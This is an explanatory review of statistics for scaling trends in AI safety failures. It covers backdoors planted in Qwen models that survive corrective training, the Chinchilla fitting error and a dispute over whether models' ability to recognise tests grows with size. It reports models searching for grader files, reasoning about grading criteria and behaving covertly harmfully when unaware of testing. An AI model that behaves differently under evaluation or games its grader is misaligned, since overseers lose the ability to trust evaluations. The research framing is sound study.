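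All three tests offered two answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers' letters, so the training may have partly taught the models how to handle this format. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 questions. The measure of effort also leaves out finding failures and checking the result, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3B and above. Canale makes no claim about frontier assistants.

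In a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor, a failure that a developer might not know about, in five Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When the training left out the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, so there were too few successful removals to fit an exponent.

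### Fixed and relative targets

The exponent for false answers depends heavily on the target. Before correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers to 53% of questions and the largest to 12%. To reach the target of 10%, the smallest had to improve by 43 percentage points and the largest by 2. Larger models may look easy to correct because they started close to the target.

Canale checked this by setting each model's target at half its own starting rate, so the target fell from 53% to about 26% at one end and from 12% to 6% at the other. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, which no longer supports a conclusion. (The first figure is 0.09 instead of −0.05 because this check used the first checkpoint that met the target, without requiring a second.) For risky dispositions, where the starting rate was between 37% and 48% at every size, the exponent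 changed only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44.

Both targets are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A developer who must keep false answers below 10% wants to know what resources it takes to reach that level, and larger models do need fewer relative to their size. A researcher who asks whether larger models learn more from each correction should prefer the relative target, but the evidence for an advantage of larger models is much weaker on that target.

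### Slopes at the top of the range

One exponent for the whole range from 0.5B to 72B can also hide a change in slope. The local slope is the exponent that describes the curve near one size, and it matters more for the next model than the average slope does. Canale estimated it by leaving out small models and by fitting a curve that could bend:

| Fit | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
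| All sizes, 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Local slope at 72B, from the bending curve | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Correcting risky dispositions in a 720B model will take 3 times as much compute as in the 72B model if the slope stays at 0.48, and almost 10 times as much if it stays at 0.99. For false answers, the same increase in model size multiplies the compute by 0.9 or 14, depending on the slope used. The slopes at 72B are very uncertain (the interval for false answers runs from 0.04 to 2.34), and Canale did not register these fits in advance. Still, the fits show that "scaling helps" describes the range as a whole and may not hold for the largest models.

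Some of the bend comes from the smallest model, which lost general ability during correction and met the target in only one of its six runs on these two failures. Its high cost raises the left end of the line, which lowers the overall exponent. A replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B again gave exponents below 0.9 for both failures. But when Canale left out the smallest Qwen3 model, the exponent for risky dispositions rose from 0.30 to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20).

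### Why a sum of power laws steepens

Rising slopes are what we should expect if a failure has several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the effort to correct it is

N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5,

where the first term is the cost of a common kind of failure and the second the cost of a rarer kind that grows faster.

| N | First term | Second term | Total | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
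| 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 316 | 348 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 |

The local slope is an average of the two exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. At N = 1 the second term contributes about 1%, so the slope is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.51. At N = 100 the terms are equal, so the slope is 1. The faster term's share grows with N, so the slope always rises. Canale proves this for any number of power laws with positive coefficients, and shows that the slope rises fastest where the exponents, weighted by their shares, are most spread out.

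If a researcher measured the effort at N = 1, 10 and 100 and fitted a single power law, the exponent would be 0.65. The fit would explain 99% of the variation on logarithmic axes, so the plot would look convincing. But it would forecast 82 at N = 1,000, where the true value is 348, and its forecast at N = 10,000 would be too low by a factor of 28.

The proof requires every part to keep growing or shrinking as a power law. If some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger models, a forecast fitted to small models can be too high instead of too low. The result therefore applies better to effort or to counts of distinct failures than to failure rates near their ceiling.

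An analyst can look for steepening by calculating the slope between each pair of neighbouring model sizes, but the largest pair often has the fewest runs. In Canale's sycophancy test, the slope between 32B and 72B was 4.1, which seemed to show that the number of examples needed for correction was rising very fast. That slope depended on a single 72B run, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more seeds at 72B, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs included, the exponent for the whole range was 0.83, and the apparent steep rise at the top had mostly disappeared.

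## How wide the confidence band should be

The shaded band on a scaling plot is often narrower than the range needed to forecast a failure rate. The same straight-line fit can produce three different intervals. The interval for the slope gives a range for how fast the failure rate changes with model size. The interval for the fitted curve gives a range for the average failure rate across hypothetical models of a given size. The prediction interval gives a range for the failure rate of a single new model, which will differ from that average.

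### From the slope to the next model

Suppose an analyst measures failure rates at n model sizes, takes base-10 logarithms of the rates and sizes, and fits a straight line by least squares. Let x̄ be the mean log size and Sxx the sum of the squared distances of the log sizes from that mean. The scatter around the line is s, the square root of the sum of the squared misses divided by n − 2. At a log size of x₀, the half-widths of the three intervals are

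slope: t·s/√Sxx

fitted curve: t·s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

new model: t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval it is 1.96 with unlimited data, and larger when there are too few points to estimate the scatter well. In the last formula, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, and it grows as the forecast moves further from the tested sizes.

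Here are the half-widths when the tested sizes are evenly spaced over a hundredfold range and the forecast is for a model ten times larger than the largest:

| Sizes tested | t | Slope | Fitted curve | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 9.0s | 19.4s | 23.2s |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.7s | 3.5s | 4.5s |
| 24 | 2.1 | 0.7s | 1.5s | 2.5s |

If s is 0.1, failure rates typically miss the line by a factor of about 1.26. The prediction interval then extends 2.3 orders of magnitude above and below the line with three sizes, and 0.45 with six. If the line forecasts a failure rate of 10%, the interval from three sizes runs from 0.05% to far above 100%, which is almost useless to the developer. The interval from six sizes runs from 3.6% to 28%.

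Nearly all of this improvement comes from t. Fitting the line's height and slope to three points leaves only one piece of information about scatter. With normally distributed errors, s is less than a tenth of the true scatter about 8% of the time, so a neat line through three points is weak evidence of a regular trend. Training each of the three sizes twice, with different seeds, would give a half-width of 4.1s, slightly smaller than with six sizes, provided the trend is straight and all the scatter comes from the seeds. Training six sizes would make it easier to notice a bend in the trend.

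With more data, the interval for the fitted curve shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval stays at least as wide as the scatter between models. A plot of many models can therefore have a thin band with most of the points outside it. The narrower band is the right one for checking whether a trend exists, and plotting programs such as ggplot2 and seaborn draw it by default. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, illustrate extrapolation with such a band for average loss, and state that the band assumes a known floor and a true power law.

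*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier forecasts of benchmark scores gave only single values, with no band. It calculated 95% prediction intervals for language models' scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed result. The intervals' width came mainly from the spread of scores around the trend, so a band covering only the uncertainty in the fitted curve would have left out most of the total uncertainty.

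### What the formula omits

The formula assumes that the true trend is a straight line, that the points scatter around it independently, and that the next model comes from the same process as the others.

If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, adding more sizes can make the interval misleading. In the earlier example, correcting the failure takes an effort of N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5. An analyst who measures this without error at six sizes from N = 1 to 100 and fits a line on logarithmic axes gets a 95% prediction interval of 41 to 132 at N = 1,000, but the true value is 348. The formula treats the bend as scatter of a constant size, while the gap between the line and the true curve keeps growing beyond the tested range. With only three sizes, the interval runs from 0.6 to about 10,500 and includes the true value only because it is so wide.

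The formula can even give an interval of zero width. In the earlier example, failure rates of 1%, 4% and 16% lie exactly on a power law, so s is zero. Yet a logistic curve fits almost as well and gives a much lower forecast.

Because s measures only how a family's models scatter around their own line, it doesn't show whether the whole family fails more often than other models of the same size. With s = 0.1, six sizes from one family give an interval that extends a factor of 2.8 either way. If failure rates in different families typically differ by a factor of three, the rate for a model from another family will often fall outside this interval.

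A change in training can also distort the fitted line. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that a forecast from a straight-line fit is a weighted sum of the measured values, so an error at one scale carries into the extrapolation. In the three-size example, the weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 from smallest to largest. Suppose the developer gives only the largest model an extra round of safety training, which halves its failure rate. The forecast for the next model falls by 60%, but that model's actual failure rate should fall by only half if it receives the same training with the same effect, and not at all without that training.

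### An interval that would have needed 600,000 training runs

A famous interval in scaling research was far too narrow because of an error in the fitting program. In the 2022 paper that introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70M to over 16B parameters, to find the best balance between model size and training text. They estimated it in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula

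L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the final loss, with N for parameters and D for training tokens as before. Under this formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^b, where b = 1 − a. The paper gave intervals of 0.454 to 0.455 for a and 0.542 to 0.543 for b. The two exponents must add up to 1, but no pair of values from these intervals does.

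Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the third method by recovering the data from a figure. They converted the paper's PDF into a format that lists the position and colour of every point. The position gave each model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its loss, to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five outliers with very little training text for their size. Refitting the formula to the other 240 gave different constants:

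| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refit gave an 80% interval for the exponent a that was about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width of 0.001. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs as the 240 in the refit. That would be 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

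Besiroglu and colleagues explained the discrepancy in a revised version, after Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, had identified and confirmed the main cause. A fitting program adjusts the constants until further improvements are tiny. The original team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. It also stopped early when the team refitted the formula to resampled data to calculate the intervals. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits all gave nearly the same constants and the intervals were very narrow.

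Rounding caused a second problem. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, rounding β raises the term for limited data by about 13%. Rounding accounts for most of the visible gap between the published formula and the data, but even the unrounded constants fit significantly worse than the refit.

Because of these errors, the original fit put the optimal ratio at about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit puts it at about 20, which agrees with their other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later studies that relied on the faulty constants, including work by their own organisation, Epoch AI, on the trade-off between a model's size and the cost of running it.

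The replication also misjudged the height of some labels on the model-size axis, as the blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (Shape of Code, 2024) found by extracting the points again. The blogger's first correction placed a reference line at exactly 40B, but after Besiroglu and Erdil questioned this, the blogger used a neighbouring plot to place it at 39.55B. Refitting with the corrected sizes left E, α and β unchanged to two decimal places. A rose from 514, its value in the replication's first version, to 549, a change well within its standard error.

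The Chinchilla paper's main conclusion, that developers should increase parameters and training tokens at about the same rate, therefore still holds. But all three methods used the same team's training runs, so their agreement cannot rule out a problem with the runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) also mentions work by Czech and colleagues showing that the second method can be biased. The refit's uncertainty is large. For models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

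### Fitting choices that papers leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues could investigate the Chinchilla fit because Hoffmann's team had described their method in detail. Many researchers describe much less. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and only 19 provided analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most papers that gave the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Most of the 51 reported no meaningful check of the law, such as testing it on larger models.

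Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs (the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian and colleagues' models and their own), changing one choice at a time. On the Chinchilla data, starting the search from Hoffmann's published constants returned almost the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. At large compute budgets, the recommended ratio was below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only runs with at least 22. Results also varied greatly depending on whether the researchers tuned the learning rate for each model. A confidence interval calculated for one set of choices does not include the variation that comes from making different ones.

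Even when researchers agree on the formula and the data, several sets of constants may fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published collections of training runs. For each, they searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this gap arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in a simulated example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These ranges leave out variation between repeated training runs, because each model was trained only once.

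### Resampling three or four models

Besiroglu and colleagues calculated their standard errors with the bootstrap, a common method for scaling fits. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 4,000 times and used the spread of the refitted constants to estimate how much they would vary if someone repeated the study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) cautions that the bootstrap is "not assumption-free". In particular, the observed points must be varied enough to represent all the points the researchers might have observed.

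Three points are too few for a bootstrap confidence interval. The bootstrap draws three points from the original three with repeats allowed, which gives 27 equally likely draws. Three of these repeat a single point, so they don't determine a line. Six include every point and reproduce the original line. The other 18 include two different points, and the line passes exactly through both. The bootstrap therefore produces only four different slopes, and its 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest.

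This interval contains the true slope only if one of the two segments between neighbouring points is too steep and the other too shallow. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, this happens two times in three, so the "95%" interval is really a 67% interval. Coverage is even lower for forecasts. With evenly spaced model sizes and normally distributed errors, the range of bootstrap lines contains the failure rate of a model one step beyond the largest only 57% of the time. The t formula's prediction interval is much wider and would contain that rate 95% of the time.

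With four sizes, about a third of the draws contain only one or two different sizes, too few to determine the three constants of a power law with a floor. Intervals from a few points can also be very wide. *Non-perturbative CPMG scaling and qutrit-driven breakdown under compiled superconducting-qubit control* (2026), a physics paper, reports a bootstrap interval for one exponent of 0.28 to 1.03 with five points and 0.98 to 1.01 with ten.

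He, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with small samples in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by adding checks that do not depend on the bootstrap. They measured how agents' success improved with more training environments, tasks or attempts per task, using six amounts of each and three seeds per amount. They acknowledge that a close fit is weak evidence when a curve has three constants and few points. In their main setting, adding two more amounts changed each exponent by at most 0.01, and removing any one amount changed it by at most 0.015. They also compared the slopes between neighbouring points without fitting a curve. Environments helped most in every comparison. They claim only this ordering of the exponents, not their exact values.

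Some researchers keep the tested sizes fixed and resample the misses around the fitted curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a version of this method, as does *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial markets. *M3* gives a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.51 for one exponent and states that the interval depends on the assumed curve and omits variation between training runs. The method also underestimates the variance when there are very few points. Least squares pulls the line towards the points, so the variance of the misses is on average only a third of the true variance with three points, and half with four.

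*WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial markets of AI agents and estimated the share of harmful agents at which a market collapses in half of the runs. It fitted a power law to this share across six market sizes and calculated an interval by resampling 12 seeds. The interval covers chance differences between runs at those six sizes, but not the possibility that the trend changes in larger markets.

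Resampling cannot make up for having too few models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) resampled 26 to 29 models to check whether its correlations depended on which models it had tested, and notes that resampling does not add models. For groups of ten or fewer, it instead counted how many possible orderings of the models would give a correlation at least as strong. A perfect trend in one direction or the other appears by chance one time in three with three models and one time in twelve with four, so no result from three or four models can reach the usual 5% standard on this test.

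### A band for a safety decision

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that a bootstrap band shows the uncertainty of the fit but leaves out the scatter of new results and the error from a wrong curve. They propose calibrating the band on practice forecasts. They sort the runs by scale, fit the curve to the smallest 40%, forecast the rest and record the errors. They repeat this with more and more runs in the fit. The range of these errors sets the band's width, so the band accounts for scatter and any bias that has already appeared.

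This method needs many runs. A 90% band that leaves 5% at each end requires at least 19 recorded errors. If every fit uses at least three model sizes, a study with six sizes yields only six practice forecasts, and those forecasts are not independent. The method also assumes that the next step in scale will resemble the earlier ones, which would be false if a failure had a threshold just beyond the tested models.

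With fewer models, a developer has to add the missing sources of uncertainty separately. Suppose the developer will go ahead with a model only if its failure rate is very likely to be below 1%. Six smaller models, with s = 0.1, give a forecast of 0.3% for a model ten times larger than the largest tested. What matters here is the upper end of the band, so the limits below are one-sided and allow a 5% chance of a higher rate:

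| What the band includes | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the fitted curve | 0.56% |
| Scatter of one new model | 0.66% |
| Changes in training, with a standard deviation of a factor of two | 1.2% |
| A second plausible curve that forecasts twice the rate | 2.4% |

Each row adds to the ones above it. A developer would go ahead based on the first or second row, but not the third or fourth. The factor of two for changes in training is invented. A developer could estimate the real figure from how far off its forecasts for earlier models were. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, the largest miss was a factor of 21.

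The measurements must also be precise enough. Reducing the scatter from sampling error alone to 0.1 takes about 19 observed failures per model, which means about 19,000 trials at a failure rate of 0.1%. If training runs fall into two clusters, the developer needs a separate band for each.

Training and testing an intermediate model can narrow the band. If the developer first forecasts a model three times the size of the largest one tested, instead of ten times, the half-width of the prediction interval falls only from 4.5s to 3.9s. The gap between different curves' forecasts shrinks much more. In the example with failure rates of 1%, 4% and 16%, the gap between the logistic curve and the power law falls from 19 percentage points for a 1,000B model to 4 for a 300B model.

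## A disputed case: recognising a test as models grow

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In 2025, researchers reported that it grows as a power law with model size, which would help developers forecast it in larger models. Two studies in 2026 found weak, irregular or falling trends instead. The dispute involves nearly every choice that can affect a scaling curve, and anyone can download the models to check the results.

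If a model recognises a test, it might behave well only until the test ends. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described models that searched for files such as "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about the grading criteria. When researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, covert harmful behaviour increased. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

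### Measuring awareness with a probe

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. A linear probe combines these numbers into a single score. Both sides of the dispute used a method that Nguyen and colleagues had developed on a 70B model. It starts from 203 short questions, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with one answer that fits a test and one that fits real use. At each layer, the researchers average the activations for each kind of answer and calculate

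v = (m_test − m_use) / ‖m_test − m_use‖,

where m_test and m_use are the two averages and the division gives v a length of 1. For a new prompt, they multiply the activation at each token by v, number by number, add up the products, and average the result over the tokens.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 5) for test answers and (0, 1) for real-use answers. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with an average activation of (2, 1) scores 2.0, and one with (1, 0) scores 0.6. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

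The researchers then score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half typical of tests and half of real use, and calculate the AUROC. A value of 0.8 means that in 80% of pairs with one prompt from each group, the prompt from one group scores above the prompt from the other. Such a value shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it.

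### The reported power law

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. They plotted how far each model's AUROC was from 0.5 against its parameter count, on a logarithmic axis, and added a smoothed trend line. They described the result as a power law but reported no exponent, measure of fit or confidence interval. A smoothed line follows the local average of the points, so it would also rise if the true relation were a straight line or a logistic curve.

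The paper reports 15 models from four families, but names only ten from those families:

| Family | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Phi-3 | 3.6B, 14B |
| GPT-OSS | 20B |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B, 70B |

The other five may be Qwen2.5 models, which the main plot leaves out. Only Gemma-3 appears in more than two sizes, and the researchers call its 27B model an outlier. The two smallest models are both from Gemma-3 and the largest is from Llama-3.1, so the overall slope partly reflects differences between families. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3.6B parameters per token, so plotting it by active parameters would move it left by a factor of more than five.

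Leaving out Qwen affects the conclusion most directly, because awareness did not increase with size in that family. Chaudhary and colleagues originally planned to study the Qwen and Llama families, according to an abstract in their forum post. They excluded Qwen because its smaller models showed unusually strong awareness at unusual layers, and because other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. They published the Qwen results in an appendix. But if they excluded a family partly because it didn't follow the trend, the remaining families are weak evidence that the trend is general.

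Measuring distance from 0.5 treats an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7. This makes sense for checking whether a layer separates the two groups at all, but a developer who wants to detect test recognition also needs to know which group scores higher. In one of Heidari and colleagues' models, the direction reversed between benchmarks. When they averaged the probe's score over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.3 in the middle and later layers, and a cut-off chosen on two other benchmarks was wrong more often than right.

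Prompt formatting also affected the scores. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins) on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default template gave a much higher AUROC than the other two. The default is a reasonable choice because it matches the model's training, but a model's score can still change substantially with the template while its size stays the same.

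### Taking the best of many layers

The probe produces a separate AUROC for every layer, and Chaudhary and colleagues plotted only the one furthest from 0.5. This inflates the score because some layers will be further from 0.5 by chance. With n prompts in each group and no real signal, the standard error of an AUROC is

√((2n + 1)/(12n²)),

which is about 0.029 for n = 200. The more layers a researcher searches, the larger the greatest chance deviation tends to be. Gemma-3 0.27B has 18 layers and Llama-3.1 70B has 80. If layers were independent and contained no signal, the average greatest distance from 0.5 would be:

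| Layers searched | Sampling error only (0.029) | Layers vary more (0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Sampling error alone would lift the 70B model above the 0.27B model by less than 0.02. If layers also vary for other reasons, as in the last column, the advantage is about 0.04. Such reasons include differences in topic between the two groups of prompts. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of layers is smaller than the actual number, and the real inflation should be smaller too. Selection therefore probably explains some of the height of the points, but not a large rise with model size.

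Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analysed the same problem in studies of whether different networks represent data in similar ways. Those studies often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Taking the best of M comparisons inflates the similarity score by an amount at most proportional to √(log M). Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so they can look more alike even when they are unrelated.

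They correct for this by repeating the whole selection on shuffled data. For a probe, a researcher would randomly reassign the 400 labels, calculate the AUROC at every layer, keep the one furthest from 0.5, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. A real result should be further from 0.5 than nearly all of these. After Gröger and colleagues applied the correction, one kind of similarity largely stopped increasing with model size. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove such a trend. A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer on half of the prompts and report its AUROC on the other half.

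Heidari and colleagues provide some evidence that best-layer scores reflect more than chance. In six models with 7B to 49B parameters, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.7, while probes pointing in random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

### More sizes within each family

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use:

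| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Depth of best layer (1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
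| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

The Qwen2.5 scores rise, fall and partly recover, and the Gemma 2 scores fall throughout. Manek concluded that these families do not follow a simple power law. That is a fair reading, but the points do not rule out a modest increase with model size. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen2.5 results falls by 0.01 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to +0.08. The points miss the line by about 0.05, roughly twice the sampling error, so something besides the choice of prompts makes these models differ.

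Gemma 2's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is too large to be sampling error. The 27B result is close to what picking the best layer could produce by chance, since the highest AUROC among 46 independent layers with no signal would average about 0.56. Manek reported the highest AUROC rather than the greatest distance from 0.5. A layer at 0.3 would therefore count in Chaudhary and colleagues' plot but not in Manek's, so the two methods could rank the same models differently.

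Manek also tested whether Qwen models had memorised the benchmark, since the earlier reports of contamination concerned math problems. The first check gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and compared its continuation with the real ending. Overlap was low for every model, from 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no higher for Qwen than for the other families. The second check measured how well each model predicted the text of 100 benchmark questions and 100 similar ones from elsewhere in SAD. All 11 models predicted the benchmark questions less well, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. These checks weaken the case for excluding Qwen, but the comparison questions overlapped somewhat with the benchmark, and neither check can detect general familiarity with writing about AI tests.

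The probe's results often differed from the models' answers. Qwen2.5 3B had one of the higher AUROCs, at 0.79, but its answers were 48% accurate, no better than guessing. Although AUROC and accuracy are on different scales, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% if the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, which is far above 48%. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC and also answered at chance, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

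Manek's main finding was that the best layer moved from near the end of the network in smaller models to near the start in larger ones, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5 0.5B. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. The result for Qwen2.5 14B has a simpler explanation. Its best layer, at a depth of 0.02 in a 48-layer model, is the first, and Manek recorded activations before each layer combines information from different tokens. The probe can therefore use only which words a prompt contains, so its AUROC of 0.754 is evidence that the two groups of prompts use different words, not that the model recognises a test.

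The direction of the scores also makes them hard to interpret. Manek's probe points from real use towards tests, but an AUROC above 0.5 in the table means real-use prompts scored higher. Manek attributes this to building the probe from answer tokens and then averaging over whole prompts. Manek therefore treats the AUROC only as a measure of separation.

### Behaviour across 37 models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied behaviour as well as activations. They had 37 open models, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Models of 2B or less were near chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. The paper gives no interval for the slope, and the 37 include Qwen3 models twice, with reasoning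 mode on and off.

Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. At a rate of 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, a model would have to be about 270 times larger to match the largest of these gains. Turning on reasoning changed AUROC by less than 0.015.

Much of this ability may come from recognising a prompt's format. Test prompts often look like exam questions and real ones like casual requests, so Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts that include both purposes in both formats. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, achieved by Gemma-3 1B, one of the smaller models. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It correctly classified nearly all test prompts in benchmark format, but almost no real-use prompts in that format.

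They also repeated the probe method, which allows a direct check on the family that supplied half of Chaudhary and colleagues' named models. These are the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models:

| Prompts and summary | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD prompts, best layer | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |
| SAD prompts, average over layers | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Format-controlled prompts, best layer | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.728 |

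The first row supports Chaudhary and colleagues. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 roughly follows a power law with model size, with an exponent of 0.22. Extending that curve gives an AUROC of 0.88 at 27B, where Chaudhary and colleagues found their outlier, and the maximum of 1 just below 100B, so the trend could not continue much further. The rise disappears when the prompts separate format from purpose. It also disappears in the average over layers, but that is weaker evidence because layers above and below 0.5 cancel out.

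A different kind of probe could score so close to the maximum that any trend with model size would be hidden. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe built from the difference between averages reached an AUROC of 0.707 at the best layer, while one trained on labelled SAD prompts reached 0.996 on prompts it had not seen. The trained probe can use any feature that separates the two groups, including wording and format, so its score does not show that the model recognises tests almost perfectly.

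### Judges and framing

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether the description of a situation changes how models respond to harmful requests. They gave 35 models 200 requests in their original form and in four other framings, which makes 140 comparisons with the original. Compliance changed by a statistically significant amount in 21 comparisons when another language model judged the answers, but in only one when a program searched them for keywords. For example, adding that the situation was real reduced average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2% with the judge, but from 17.9% to 17.3% with the keyword search.

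The changes do not fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when they expect a test. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer also reduced compliance, to 13.2%. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B.

Judges can also disagree about whether a model has mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the same answers from Olmo3-32B with two sets of instructions. It rated 6% of answers as showing some awareness on a scale from 0 to 3 with each score defined, and 60% on a scale from 0 to 100 with much looser instructions. The researchers then read 80 answers, drawn from four models, that only the looser judge had rated highly. Four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had received. With the stricter instructions,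 awareness was about the same in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (5.4% and 5.3%) but roughly doubled from Olmo3-7B to Olmo3-32B (3.2% to 6.1%).

### Which disagreements may be real

Chaudhary and colleagues' appendix and Manek's results both show no steady rise in awareness with size in Qwen2.5, so the disagreement is over whether the family belongs in the analysis. Including it leaves little support for the claim that awareness follows one power law in all families, though awareness could still increase with size in some.

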